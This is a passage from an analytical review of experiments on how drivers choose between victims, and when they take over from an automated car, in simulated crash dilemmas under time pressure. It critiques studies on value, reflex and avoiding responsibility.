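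The value gap did affect whom they hit (F(4, 320) = 6.03, p = 0.0001). Moran scored each choice as 1 if the driver hit the right-hand pedestrian and −1 if the driver hit the left-hand one, so an average score of *M* means that a share of (1 + *M*)/2 hit the right-hand pedestrian. The averages at gaps of −2, 0, 1 and 2 were −0.17, 0.12, 0.40 and 0.63, which correspond to 41%, 56%, 70% and 81% of drivers hitting the right-hand pedestrian. Moran gives no average for a gap of −1, but the other figures and the F value imply that 18 out of 33 drivers, or 55%, did so.

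| Value gap | More valuable pedestrian | Trials | Hit the right-hand pedestrian | Hit the less valuable pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Right, by two bands | 46 | 41% | 59% |
| −1 | Right, by one band | 33 | 55% | 45% |
| 0 | Neither | 109 | 56% | n/a |
| 1 | Left, by one band | 73 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | Left, by two bands | 64 | 81% | 81% |

Drivers hit the lower-rated pedestrian in 70% of trials when the gap in ratings was large and about 58% when it was small. These figures average the two directions of the gap to remove the general lean to the right. Overlapping values should produce this gradual pattern. The pairwise tests were significant only between gaps of −2 and 1, −2 and 2, and 0 and 2, so the difference between a small gap and no gap remains uncertain.

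### Staying in lane and leaning to the right

Given how extreme the labels were, 70% is not very high. When the pedestrian on the right was more valuable by two bands, 41% of drivers still hit that person and spared the other, which could mean hitting an "orphan" and sparing a "rapist". Few people would choose that on a questionnaire.

Moran found that drivers strongly tended to stay in their starting lane, whoever was in it. Some drivers, especially older ones, had trouble reading the labels, and a few stayed where they were because they couldn't tell the pedestrians apart. This tendency pulls the averages towards 50%, because a driver who never changes lanes will hit the less valuable pedestrian about half the time. If 60% of drivers had ignored the labels and stayed put while the other 40% always chose by value, the result for large gaps would still be 70%. We therefore can't tell from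 the averages whether value influenced everyone a little or some people a great deal.

Drivers may have steered right more often because it seemed safer for them, since the street had a wall on the left and only a large rubbish container on the right. The random mix of scenarios also put the more valuable pedestrian on the left more often than on the right, which gave drivers another reason to steer right and could have raised the overall total. That imbalance can't explain why they steered right in 56% of the trials with equal values.

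### Reacting first and choosing afterwards

Moran explains the missing delay by saying that drivers braked or began to steer as soon as the labels appeared, and only then settled on a pedestrian. Two recordings illustrate this. In one, the driver immediately steers to the middle of the road and only later commits to the pedestrian on the right. In the other, the driver brakes without changing direction and picks a side afterwards.

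In a questionnaire experiment, the key press is both the reaction and the choice, so any time spent weighing the options adds to the response time. In a car, braking is useful whoever the pedestrians are, and it gives the driver longer to decide, so someone who intends to weigh the outcomes carefully has good reason to brake first. The reaction-time result is therefore evidence against the idea that people finish weighing before they touch the controls, but only weak evidence against the idea that they weigh the outcomes at all.

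The car's direction at impact fits a late choice. Cars that hit the left-hand pedestrian were pointing 7.5 degrees to the left on average, and those that hit the right-hand one 8.4 degrees to the right. Moran concludes that drivers wanted to be sure of their choice before straightening up. It is equally possible that many drivers decided so late that they were still swerving when they hit someone.

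Drivers also looked more towards the pedestrian they hit than towards the one they spared. Moran suggests that they identified the less valuable pedestrian and aimed for that person, rather than avoiding the more valuable one. But drivers tend to look where they are going, so the gaze data may only show the direction of travel. The direct link between gaze and the difference in the pedestrians' value was not significant in the full data (p = 0.073). It was significant only after Moran removed the trials with equal values (p = 0.033).

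A better test of the theory would measure when each driver settled on a side. Moran recorded the steering throughout every trial, so it might be possible to find that moment in the data, but the thesis doesn't examine whether it came later when the victims were of equal value. The theory's prediction about choice therefore has some support from real takeovers, while its prediction about speed remains largely untested.

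The study shows when people reacted and where they steered, but it was not meant to show how many would have let the car continue if they had felt free to. Participants were told to take over in an emergency, and Moran counted a driver who never turned the wheel as having chosen the pedestrian in the current lane. That category mixes drivers who braked and held their lane, which is a same-path takeover, with any who left the car alone.

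### Reversing the car's path

If people care only about the outcomes, it shouldn't matter which one the car is heading for. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, tested this in online surveys, where respondents didn't take control of a car. American respondents saw two pictures side by side, one in which the car killed a pedestrian and one in which it killed its passenger, and clicked on the outcome they thought a manufacturer should program. In one study the car would hit the pedestrian unless it swerved, and in another it would hit a barrier and kill the passenger unless it swerved.

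Only about a quarter of respondents sacrificed the pedestrian in either version. In the combined analysis of 1,212 people, reversing the path did not significantly change the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.16, p = 0.346). Frank and colleagues conclude that people wanted to avoid harming an innocent person in the street and had no general preference for either acting or leaving things as they were.

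This is good evidence that the car's path doesn't have a large effect on how people would program it, but poor evidence about takeovers. Respondents had to click once whether they left the car on its path or made it swerve, so they had no real way of doing nothing. The small difference was also in the direction that omission bias would predict, and the confidence interval doesn't rule out a moderate effect. In contrast, Ju and Kim's students could choose to rely on the car, and more of them accepted the cliff when the car was already heading there.

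The dilemma had one life on each side, but respondents didn't see it as symmetric, and about three quarters of them preferred to save the pedestrian. Under Psychological Value Theory, a moderate initial bias toward the car's path would rarely overturn a preference that strong. The bias would have the most influence when people valued the two victims almost equally, a case Frank and colleagues didn't test.

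A third study made the numbers unequal by putting a second passenger in the car that was heading for the barrier, and the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian almost doubled (odds ratio 1.93). Among observers who had time to think, the share choosing to sacrifice the pedestrian rose from 29% to 42%. Adding a victim to one side changed people's answers much more than reversing the car's path did, as we would expect if people compare outcomes. The comparison is between separately recruited samples, so differences between the participants may explain some of the change.

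Other changes to the scenario show that "value" depends on more than the number of people. Making the second passenger a child had almost no effect. Moving a lone passenger from the front seat to the back more than doubled the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian, perhaps because someone in the front seat looks like a driver and so seems more responsible. Respondents were also less willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who was crossing against a red light than one on an ordinary crossing, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A theory of value can explain any of these results afterwards by adjusting the values, so researchers can only use it to make real predictions if they measure the values beforehand, as Moran's design did by using existing ratings.

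Time mattered in these surveys too. In the first study, 21.5% of those who answered quickly sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those who took longer. But respondents could ignore the timer, so Frank and colleagues excluded anyone who took more than seven seconds under a five-second limit or less than seven seconds under a thirty-second one. Those excluded made up almost a quarter of the sample and may differ from the rest.

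The position of the victims can strongly affect people's choices in a driving task. Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, had 31 students steer by hand in a simulator with the brakes switched off. A bus and a truck were in the lane to the left, one behind the other, and the rear vehicle pulled out into the student's path. The researchers counted sparing the bus as the utilitarian choice because it might hold more people. Students spared the bus in 80% of trials when the truck pulled out, but in only 40% when the bus did.

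If the students had only been weighing a bus against a truck, swapping the two vehicles should have made little difference. But when the truck pulled out, they could spare the bus by going straight or swerving right. When the bus pulled out, the utilitarian choice was to swerve left into the truck, and overall the students swerved right about twice as often as left. Some may also have seen no reason to spare the bus, because it was a city bus with no visible passengers. These results, like Moran's, suggest that when people have to steer, the layout of the road can affect their choices about as much as the value of the victims does.

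### Counting people while driving

The strongest support for the weighing view comes from people who were driving the car themselves. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) analysed the choices of 189 people in virtual reality. The discussion of self-protection covered these participants' readiness to sacrifice themselves. The car moved at a constant 36 km/h through fog, which hid the people on the road until the driver had four seconds to decide. Participants could change lanes with the arrow keys until 15 metres before the collision, when the computer took control away.

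With one adult in one lane and two in the other, only 7 of the 189 participants hit the pair. With one against four, 12 hit the larger group, and with one against six, 7 did. So between 94% and 96% spared the larger group, even when it had only one more person. The computer placed the car in either lane at random, so most people must have changed lanes whenever the larger group was ahead of them.

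Participants also weighed age, sparing children over adults and adults over old people. They still favoured children over kneeling adults of the same height, so they weren't simply steering at the taller figure. But when a standing adult was in one lane and a kneeling adult in the other, they hit the standing one more often, even though that dilemma is symmetric by number and age. Perhaps they thought a kneeling person was more likely to die.

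In another set of trials, one person stood on the pavement and between two and seven stood in the road. Most participants drove onto the pavement to spare the larger group, though the choice became more consistent once there were at least three people in the road. Only 2.6% of the choices would have to change for each participant to fit a fixed rule, such as "drive onto the pavement to save three or more". Such consistency is difficult to explain unless participants compared the outcomes in some way.

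These drivers were much more consistent than Moran's (roughly 95% versus 70%), and any of several differences between the studies could account for the gap. These drivers could see the number of people at a glance, whereas Moran's participants had to read two labels. These drivers also had about a second longer, could not brake, changed lanes with a single key press, and had no automation to interrupt. No study has separated the effects of these differences. Time limits may also affect the reluctance to change lanes, since *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* found an omission bias with four seconds to decide but not with one.

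Faulhaber and colleagues tell us less about symmetry, because none of their trials on the number of victims had equal groups and they did not report response times. Their results can show that people compare outcomes when driving, but not whether the comparison takes longer when the outcomes are close, or whether people would interrupt a car to act on it.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary the symmetry of a dilemma and record both how many people take over from an automated car and how quickly. Moran's *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure* comes closest on timing but did not give people a real option of leaving the car alone. In that experiment, 61 people watched videos of an automated car and could intervene to move it into the left lane. The videos always showed five pedestrians on one side and either one or none on the other, so the harms were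 never equal.

Moran proposed two useful follow-up studies. One would use short videos in which people could not brake, only stay in the lane or leave it, so their first response would also be their choice. The other would program the car to hit one victim rather than another and record whether people overrode it.

A combined version could announce the car's path and give drivers the same amount of time to respond in every trial. Hitting the people on the announced path would be worse than hitting those in the other lane in some trials, equally bad in others, and less bad in the rest. If drivers weigh the outcomes, they should take over and change the outcome most often when the car is heading for the worse harm, and least often when it is heading for the lesser one. When the harms are equal, drivers who change the path anyway should commit to a direction late.

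The experiment would need at least two time budgets to separate people who trust the car from those who run out of time. A longer budget would give undecided people time to choose. If outcome-changing takeovers then rose much more when the victims were equal than when they were unequal, that would suggest some of the apparent trust in the car was indecision.

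## The view that time pressure and reflex decide

An emergency may leave too little time to weigh two outcomes. According to the reflex view, people with one to three seconds to act simply avoid whatever is in front of them, and researchers interpret the action as a moral choice only afterwards, when they count the victims. Researchers would classify swerving away from five pedestrians and hitting one as the utilitarian choice, but the driver might have swerved in the same way if the obstacles had been dustbins.

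It is plausible that time pressure and reflex decide what drivers do. Drivers need about 2.7 seconds on average for their first input in an ordinary takeover, and Moran's drivers reacted no more slowly when the two pedestrians were equally valued. Even with no victims and no time limit, people in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) needed up to 3.5 seconds on average to decide whether to accept an automated car's suggestion.

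"Reflex" loosely covers several responses to having little time. Drivers may dodge, leaving the lane regardless of what is in the other one. They may act too late or not at all, and so stay in the lane. Or they may turn blindly, ending up on either side about equally often. These failures produce different patterns in the data, and the studies below don't all show the same one.

### Five pedestrians in the way

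The most direct evidence comes from *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, a 2021 online experiment by Yahoodik, Samuel and Yamani. The 61 participants could move an automated car into the left lane. One, two or three seconds before impact, five pedestrians appeared in one lane, and half the time a single pedestrian appeared in the other.

Participants could intervene only by changing the car's lane, so every takeover changed the outcome. Their first action was also their choice, which avoids the problem of drivers who brake first and decide afterwards. But only one of the four layouts can distinguish people who compare outcomes from those who dodge.

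| In the car's lane | In the other lane | Someone comparing outcomes | Someone dodging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Nobody | Switches | Switches |
| Five | One | Switches | Switches |
| One | Five | Stays | Switches |
| Nobody | Five | Stays | Stays |

Participants generally avoided the group of five, as both views predict, but they were more likely to veer into the five with one second left than with two or three. Yahoodik and colleagues conclude that people have a limited ability to respond to ethical scenarios when they take over at short notice. If the extra swerves into the five happened when one pedestrian was ahead, people were probably dodging that pedestrian. If they also happened when the car's own lane was empty, people had nothing to dodge and were pressing blindly.

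In *Ethical decision-making in older drivers during critical driving situations*, Singh, Yahoodik and colleagues (2024) repeated the task with 204 North Americans aged either 18 to 30 or 65 and over. The position of the pedestrians and the time to collision again affected people's choices, so the earlier result was probably not due to chance in a small sample. Age also affected choices, but the published summary is inconsistent about whether younger or older people switched lanes more often.

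### The same choice with bollards

If people are only avoiding obstacles, it shouldn't matter whether the obstacles are alive. Kaul and Yamani (2021), in *Ethics or Self-Preservation?*, ran the experiment with bollards instead of pedestrians. When five bollards stood ahead, participants intervened about 96% of the time, whether the other lane was empty or held one bollard.

Kaul's *Ethics or Self Preservation?* (2021) gives the fuller account. Thirty people took part, but Kaul excluded 11 because they pressed the space bar when the road was empty or did the experiment more than once. The remaining 19 each watched 16 videos. Four had no bollards, and the other 12 covered every combination of layout and time.

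The informative trials are those with one bollard ahead and five in the other lane. The 19 participants switched into the five in 54% of these trials overall, but the rate was 89% with one second left (about 17 of 19 responses) and only 36% with two or three seconds left (about 14 of 38).

Kaul suggests that people respond more randomly under time pressure. But if people pressed at random, nine or ten out of 19 would end up in the other lane, and 17 or more would end up there only about once in 2,700 experiments. A response that consistent looks much more like dodging. It also can't be a habit of swerving right, because they could only switch to the left lane.

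The result needs testing in a larger study before anyone relies on it. Kaul calls the comparison anecdotal and found no significant effect of time across the whole experiment, though nearly everyone pressed in the trials with five bollards ahead, so time could have made little difference there. The task may also have encouraged dodging, because a participant who pressed whenever anything was ahead, without counting the bollards, would have picked the less damaging lane in 9 of the 12 videos with bollards.

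If people did treat bollards and pedestrians alike, a lane change away from five pedestrians would not, on its own, be evidence of a moral motive. The motive could still be present when the victims are people, since a driver might press the same key to protect the car from bollards as to protect pedestrians. Kaul offers two other explanations. Participants may have seen little difference between the two kinds of computer graphics, or they may have avoided groups partly out of self-preservation, since five obstacles look more dangerous to hit than one.

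The results with bollards are also difficult to explain as reflex. With two or three seconds to decide, participants mostly stayed on course for the single bollard, whereas someone reflexively dodging the obstacle ahead would have switched toward the five. People with slightly more time therefore seem to have compared the outcomes even though nobody could die. This suggests that comparing outcomes is a general habit of drivers, not one specific to moral dilemmas.

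A better test would put objects and people in the same scene. With five bollards ahead and one pedestrian in the other lane, a driver avoiding the larger obstacle would hit the pedestrian, while a driver who cared about the pedestrian would hit the bollards.

### Two seconds at the wheel

Steering by hand under time pressure produces a different failure. In *Ethical decision making behind the wheel* (2020), Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues had 32 people drive a full-size Ford surrounded by projection screens. The simulation had no automation, but the researchers imitated distraction. Shortly before a crosswalk, they blacked out the screens five times for two seconds each, as if the driver kept looking down at something in the car. Fog and a bend then hid the pedestrians until two seconds before impact, or about 40 metres at 45 mph (72 km/h).

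Sixteen drivers found five pedestrians in their lane and one to the left. Seven of them steered left and hit the one (43% in the paper, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 69%). The other nine hit the five. Samuel and colleagues contrast this with a virtual trolley experiment from 2012 by Navarrete and colleagues, in which 89% of participants saved the larger group. They conclude that two seconds is too little time for people to make the choice they would make with longer to decide. (Navarrete's participants also operated a switch and did not have to steer a car, so time was not the only difference.)

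The other 16 drivers had the same five pedestrians ahead but nobody in the left lane. Only ten of them avoided the group, and six drove into it.

Those six can't have been sparing anyone, and no moral principle supports what they did. They most likely failed to get out of the way in time. If the same share of the first group was also too late, that accounts for six of the nine drivers who hit the five, and the other three might have held back because of the single pedestrian. A difference of three drivers between two groups of 16 could easily be due to chance.

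Wang and colleagues later described this result as 57% of drivers choosing inaction. But Samuel and colleagues didn't record steering or braking, so some of those drivers may have turned the wheel too late. They had also asked everyone to keep to the right-hand lane, and some may have hesitated to break that instruction.

The physics of swerving may explain much of the rest. Samuel and colleagues cite research in which 85% of drivers responded to a suddenly revealed hazard within 1.4 seconds and 95% within 1.7, and conclude that two seconds should be enough. That is enough time to respond, but a driver who starts to steer after 1.4 seconds has only 0.6 seconds left to move the car. A car swerving hard, with a sideways acceleration of half that of gravity, moves less than a metre in that time and needs about one second to move 2.5 metres. The driver will probably hit the people ahead whatever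 she has decided about them.

The drivers' opinions did not reliably predict what they did. Those who hit the single pedestrian rated the statement that vehicles should protect as many pedestrians as possible at an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale. Those who hit the five rated it at 4.0, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.25). Drivers who avoided the five did not differ significantly from those who hit them on any of the 16 questions, but with so few people, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

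The table of answers also appears to have its two columns swapped. The averages under "utilitarian" fit a group of 15 people and those under "non-utilitarian" fit a group of 17, but 15 drivers hit the five, which is the non-utilitarian choice. With the columns corrected, drivers who avoided the five agreed somewhat more that it is right to harm one person to save many (3.35 against 2.87, p = 0.19).

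Samuel and colleagues also tracked eye movements and argue that stress fixed the drivers' attention on the people ahead, but the eye-movement data support this only weakly. In the first group, fewer drivers glanced at the right-hand edge of the crosswalk in the last two seconds than in earlier intervals, though that decline had begun before any pedestrian was visible. Their glances to the left, where the single pedestrian and the way out were, did not change measurably, and neither kind of glance changed in the second group.

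### A swerve to the right that looks like ethics

Drivers who manage to swerve may favour one direction, which can be mistaken for a moral preference. The clearest example is an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which students steered by hand while a bus or truck pulled out in front of them.

Wang and colleagues also varied how long the two vehicles were in view before impact. The students spared the bus in 44% of trials when they could see the vehicles for four seconds, 74% with five and 61% with seven. The danger always began about two seconds before impact, when the rear vehicle pulled out. Longer viewing therefore gave students more time to study the road beforehand but did not change how long they had to choose.

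Wang and colleagues see support for the idea that having time to process the surroundings leads to more utilitarian choices, at least when the truck pulled out. In those trials, the share who spared the bus rose from 65% to 84% and then 90%. When the bus pulled out, the shares were 23%, 65% and 32%, a pattern that time does not easily explain. Every student faced the scenarios in the same order, and the results form a much clearer pattern when arranged in that order.

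| Order | Vehicle that pulled out | Time in view | Spared the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truck | 4 s | 65% |
| 2 | Bus | 5 s | 65% |
| 3 | Truck | 5 s | 84% |
| 4 | Bus | 7 s | 32% |
| 5 | Bus | 4 s | 23% |
| 6 | Truck | 7 s | 90% |

Students spared the bus more often each time the truck pulled out, and less often each time the bus did. Both trends could come from a growing habit of going straight on or swerving right, which would spare the bus when it stayed in the left lane and hit it when it pulled out. The students' ethics would not have to change. The design does not separate practice from viewing time, so the habit is not proven, but it fits all six results, while viewing time does not.

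The students' overall habits suggest something similar. Across all trials, they swerved right in about 44%, swerved left in 21% and went roughly straight in 35%. Going right or straight when the truck pulls out spares the bus. A driver with the same habits who never noticed which vehicle was the bus would therefore score as utilitarian in 79% of trials, and the students scored 80%.

When the bus pulls out, the same driver would have to swerve left to spare it, which happens 21% of the time. The students spared it 40% of the time, and concern for the bus may explain some of the difference. But part of it may come from the scoring, because Wang and colleagues also counted driving off the road as utilitarian, and a student who swerved off the road to the right would have missed the bus too.

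Drivers may have swerved right because the experiment took place in the United States, where cars keep to the right. With danger ahead and on the left, the right-hand side is the obvious way out. Wang and colleagues suggest that the swerve is instinctive but depends on a learned sense of where the risk lies. If so, drivers in Britain or Japan should tend to swerve left in a mirrored version of the scene, which would be an easy and useful check.

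The effect of viewing time may also depend on the kind of accident. Miller (2023), in *The Influence of Time and Location on Moral Dilemmas*, evidently analysed the same 31 students and also included scenarios with pedestrians. The share of utilitarian choices varied with viewing time when the students faced vehicles but not when they faced pedestrians. Time pressure did not affect how quickly they reacted.

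### One second or four

The cleanest test of time pressure is *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, published in 2017 by Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues at Osnabrück University. Participants again drove manually, with the same lane-changing controls as in the virtual-reality study by Faulhaber and colleagues, and had either one second or four seconds to choose. The obstacles were inanimate objects, animals, individual people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. The analysis covered 101 people, who each completed nine trials at each time limit.

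The trials with an empty lane show how often people made mistakes, since nobody has a reason to hit the only obstacle on the road. Participants hit it in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds and in 12.0% when they had one.

With four seconds, participants also showed an omission bias. The fitted coefficient of 0.47 means that, faced with two equally valued obstacles, they would stay in their starting lane about 62% of the time. With one second the bias disappeared, and a model that ignored the starting lane predicted their choices best. (The formula as printed would give the coefficient the opposite meaning, but Sütfeld and colleagues treat it as reluctance to switch throughout, so the slip is probably in the formula.)

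This counts against two versions of the reflex view. If people given one second had swerved by reflex, they would have left their starting lane more than half the time. Sütfeld and colleagues looked for this "panic reaction bias" and didn't find it. If people had been too slow to react, they would have stayed in their lane more often than with four seconds. The errors went both ways about equally, which suggests blind key presses. Participants also changed lanes more often with less time, 1.04 times per trial against 0.82. The car started in the better lane about half the time, so an average of half a change per trial would have been enough, and many participants must have been switching back and forth.

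One possible reason Kaul's participants dodged at one second, while the drivers in virtual reality didn't, is that Kaul's participants were watching a car drive itself and could act only by pressing a button to change lane. The drivers in virtual reality were already controlling the car, and keeping the lane was as much a part of driving as leaving it. Hitting five bollards is also not much worse than hitting one, whereas many of the virtual pairs set a person against an object or an animal. Under time pressure, people may be more likely to act on a strong difference in value than on a weak one.

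The absence of an omission bias also matters for theories of moral judgement. Dual-process theories hold that a fast system follows learned rules, such as not pushing anyone into danger, while a slower one works out consequences. If so, time pressure should make people more reluctant to act. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Suter and Hertwig that fits this prediction, in which people given eight seconds to answer gave fewer utilitarian answers to the hardest dilemmas than people who had to think for three minutes. A driver whose brakes have failed would have less than eight seconds to decide.

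In a University of Edinburgh thesis, Miles also found that people stayed in their lane more often under time pressure. Participants saw pictures of pedestrians in one lane and roadworks in the other, and a seven-second limit made them 1.32 times more likely to keep their lane. It also made them 1.23 times more likely to avoid the pedestrians, so they still took the pedestrians into account under pressure.

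These results need not conflict. People with four or seven seconds have time to notice that both options are bad and become reluctant to act, while people with one second may press a key before that reluctance forms. If this is right, omission bias in a takeover should be strongest when people have a moderate amount of time and weaker when they have very little, but no one has tested this on people taking over from an automated car. The setting may also matter. A later study from the same group, *How does the method change what we measure?*, compared virtual reality with written dilemmas but did not establish whether realism changes the bias.

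### Outcomes still count at short times

The same virtual-reality data give defenders of the weighing view a good reply. Even when people had only one second to choose, a model that used only the category of each obstacle (empty lane, object, animal, person or group) predicted 82% of their choices, compared with 91% for the best model at four seconds. If people had reacted without regard to what the obstacles were, the model would have done little better than the 50% expected by chance.

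The error rate explains most of the drop. A blind key press avoids the only obstacle half the time by luck, so 12.0% errors imply that about 24% of the responses at one second were blind, against about 6% at four seconds. Suppose the remaining responses followed value just as closely at both speeds. The model should then have predicted about 83% of choices at one second, almost exactly what Sütfeld and colleagues found. On this estimate, time pressure made roughly a quarter of the responses useless and left the others about as sensitive to the victims as before. (The estimate assumes that people press blindly as often when both lanes are blocked as when one is empty.)

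Sütfeld and colleagues' own interpretation is a little less favourable to weighing. They conclude that time pressure made choices less consistent, and the fitted values covered only half as wide a range at one second as at four. Both interpretations allow outcomes to matter at one second and differ mainly on how much.

When people have slightly more time, outcomes clearly affect their choices. Sütfeld and colleagues describe an experiment by Skulmowski and colleagues in which participants rode in the cockpit of a trolley and had 2.5 seconds to pick one of two tracks. In trials that set one person against many, they saved the group 96% of the time. Samuel's drivers had only half a second less and did far worse, but they had to move a car sideways at 72 km/h. The comparison suggests that many people can tell five from one in about two seconds but need longer to steer the car accordingly.

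All of these participants were looking at the screen, or had just been, when the victims appeared. A driver who looks up from a phone must first work out what is happening on the road. If that takes two of the three seconds available, the driver has about as much time to choose as the participants had in the one-second trials.

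## The view that people leave the choice to the car to avoid responsibility

Some drivers run out of time to take control, but others may deliberately leave the choice to the car so that they can say afterwards that it killed the pedestrian. On this view, doing so spares them guilt, other people's blame and perhaps prosecution. The wish to avoid responsibility could also help to explain omission bias.

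Ju and Kim's survey provides some support for this view. Although 59.4% of the students would have taken over from a car heading for the pedestrians, those who accepted the pedestrians' deaths mostly left the driving to the car. Agreement with the car does not by itself explain this, because those who accepted going off the cliff agreed with it just as much, and most of them wanted to steer.

If people leave the choice to the car to avoid responsibility, they should do so more often when they believe the manufacturer is liable. They should also feel better about doing so than about intervening, and other people should blame them less for it.

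### How it feels when the car chooses

*Virtual morality* (Benvegnù, Pluchino and Gamberini, 2021) compared the experience of steering into someone with that of sitting in a car that does so by itself. Benvegnù's doctoral thesis at the University of Padua, *Moral dilemmas in VR driving simulations* (2021), gives the full account. Fifteen people wearing virtual-reality headsets approached a fork in a simulated car whose brakes had failed. In some trials, three pedestrians stood on one road and one on the other. In others, a child stood on one road and an elderly person on the other, or one road was empty.

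Participants steered in half the trials. In the other half, they could only watch as the car chose. When both roads were occupied, the car always hit the single pedestrian or the older one. The experiment therefore compares manual driving with being a passenger and contains no takeovers. Participants nearly always made the same choices as the car when they steered, so the main difference between the two halves was who decided.

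On a nine-point scale, participants rated their responsibility for a death at 8.42 when they had steered and 2.09 when the car had. The thesis calls these figures mean ranks, but they look like average ratings. Participants were also less agitated when the car chose, and found the experience slightly less unpleasant. They preferred to steer when one road was empty.

The responsibility figures leave out four participants who scored high on a questionnaire about wanting to make a good impression. They had rated their responsibility at only 5.5 after killing someone themselves, and Benvegnù excluded them because she suspected them of playing it down. Excluding such participants is sensible in most studies, but this view is about people who play down their responsibility.

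A car that decides for its occupants can therefore spare them some distress. But these participants could not stop the car, whereas the driver in the scene with the failed brakes could take the wheel at any time.

### Telling drivers who will be liable

In Benvegnù's second experiment, people did have a choice. The 66 participants, aged 27 on average, took part on their own computers. A simulated car with failed brakes drove itself along a main road. A side road branched off at each junction, and in the four dilemmas somebody stood on both roads. Participants had four seconds, counted down on the screen, to press a button and turn into the side road, so every takeover changed the outcome.

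Benvegnù varied what participants believed about the law. One group read that under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 the driver is always fully responsible for the vehicle. Another read a passage based on a 2017 report by a German ethics commission. According to this passage, drivers who can't fully control the car in every situation, and don't have to, are not accountable for what it does, and only the companies that built it are. The third group read nothing about liability. (Neither text is a reliable guide to the law today.)

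The percentages in the thesis imply 22 people in each group, with four choices each.

| What the group read | Choices to take over |
|---|---|
| The driver is always liable | 60 of 88 (68%) |
| Nothing about liability | 53 of 88 (60%) |
| The manufacturer is liable | 49 of 88 (56%) |

The three groups are in the order that the view predicts, but that would happen by chance one time in six, and the effect of liability was not significant. The top and bottom groups differ by 12.5 percentage points. If we treat every choice as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −2 to 27 points, where positive values are in the predicted direction. The experiment is therefore compatible with no effect or a fairly large one.

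Benvegnù suggests that people either ignore the law in such emergencies or care more about doing what they think is right than about staying out of court. The text about manufacturers also may not have convinced them, because it exempted drivers who can't fully control the car, and these participants could turn it with one press. When Benvegnù later asked whether full legal responsibility should rest with a driver who chooses not to take over, this group averaged 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 9, almost exactly neutral. The group that had read that drivers are always liable averaged 6.5.

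The overall takeover rate of 61% may be too high. Of the 92 people who took part, Benvegnù excluded 14 for failing attention checks and 12 for hitting someone when the other road was empty. Inattention is the most likely reason for hitting someone needlessly, but anyone determined never to touch the controls would also have hit the person whenever they stood on the main road. If all 12 were determined not to intervene and left the car alone in every dilemma, the rate would be 52%.

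Liability had a clearer effect on how people felt. Those who had read that the manufacturer was liable felt less responsible after leaving the car in control than after taking over. In the other two groups, the difference was not significant. Knowing that someone else is liable therefore seems to ease people's consciences, even if it does not change what they do. Benvegnù contrasts this with an earlier focus group, whose members agreed that they would feel morally responsible for killing someone even if they were not legally accountable.

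Across the three groups, however, people found leaving the car alone slightly more unpleasant than taking over (2.32 against 2.64, where a lower score is worse; p = 0.029). We might expect the opposite from the headset experiment. The obvious difference is that these participants could have intervened. Some may also have wanted to take over but been too slow, which would be unpleasant for a different reason.

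Research on moral dilemmas outside driving supports the same conclusion. Benvegnù describes a 2016 study by Pletti and colleagues, who asked people how they felt about their choice and how they would have felt about the alternative. People tended to choose the option with the lower emotional cost. In dilemmas like the runaway trolley, the thought of standing by while people died caused anger and regret, which pushed them towards acting. A wish to avoid guilt can therefore lead someone either to take the wheel or to leave the car in control.

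### When the victims were nearly equal

The same experiment, which appears to be reported only in the thesis, also varied how equal the victims were. This makes it the closest so far to the missing experiment on symmetry. In the unequal dilemmas, the choice was between three people and one, or between a child and an elderly person, and the worse outcome was apparently always on the car's path. In the nearly equal ones, it was between a man and a woman, or between a man on a pedestrian crossing and a man who was not on one.

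Participants took over in 81% of the unequal dilemmas and 42% of the nearly equal ones. They also took longer when the victims were nearly equal, averaging 2.27 seconds against 1.89 (p = 0.041). Both results would be expected if people weigh outcomes. Moran's drivers did not take longer in nearly equal dilemmas, but they could brake or start to steer before choosing a victim, while participants in this study made their choice with the first press.

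However, the times are hard to trust. Their standard deviation in the nearly equal dilemmas was 2.52 seconds, which is impossible if they all fell between zero and the four-second limit. It is also unclear what time, if any, the analysis assigned to people who never pressed the button. The difference in takeover rates is much more reliable than the difference in speed.

Nearly equal dilemmas are a good test of the wish to avoid responsibility, because steering achieves so little. People left the car alone in 58% of them. Sütfeld and colleagues found an omission bias in people who were already driving and also had four seconds to choose. That bias implies that about 62% would stay in their lane when the obstacles were equally valued. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the comparison gives no sign that automation makes people much more reluctant to steer into someone. Despite any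 reluctance, most people steered to save a child or to save two extra lives.

### Blame for overriding a car and for failing to

A driver can escape blame by leaving the choice to the car only if other people would blame them less for it. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked Americans to judge written accounts of fatal crashes. Each car had a main driver and a backup whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine, but the relevant cases here are those in which a machine drove and a human was the backup.

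In one account, the car was on a safe course and the human steered it into a pedestrian. In another, the car was heading for a pedestrian and the human failed to steer it into an empty lane. Respondents rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility out of 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

In the first study, 786 respondents gave the human an average blame score of 86.9 for overriding a car that was right and 72.7 for failing to correct a car that was wrong. In a second study, the averages were 83.1 and 70.2. People therefore blame a driver less for failing to correct the car's mistake than for wrongly overriding it, but only by 13 or 14 points.

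Suppose a driver cares only about avoiding blame, isn't sure whether the car is making a mistake, and won't be blamed if nobody dies. If *q* is the probability that the car is making a mistake, the expected blame is 72.7 × *q* for leaving the car alone and 86.9 × (1 − *q*) for overriding it. These are equal when *q* is 0.54. A driver who wanted only to save the pedestrian would intervene whenever *q* was above 0.50, so the fear of blame would change the decision only when *q* was between 0.50 and 0.54. The second study also gives a threshold of 0.54.

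The third study used moral dilemmas with five pedestrians in one lane and one in the other. The table shows the results alongside those of the first study.

| What the human did | Human | Car or its makers |
|---|---|---|
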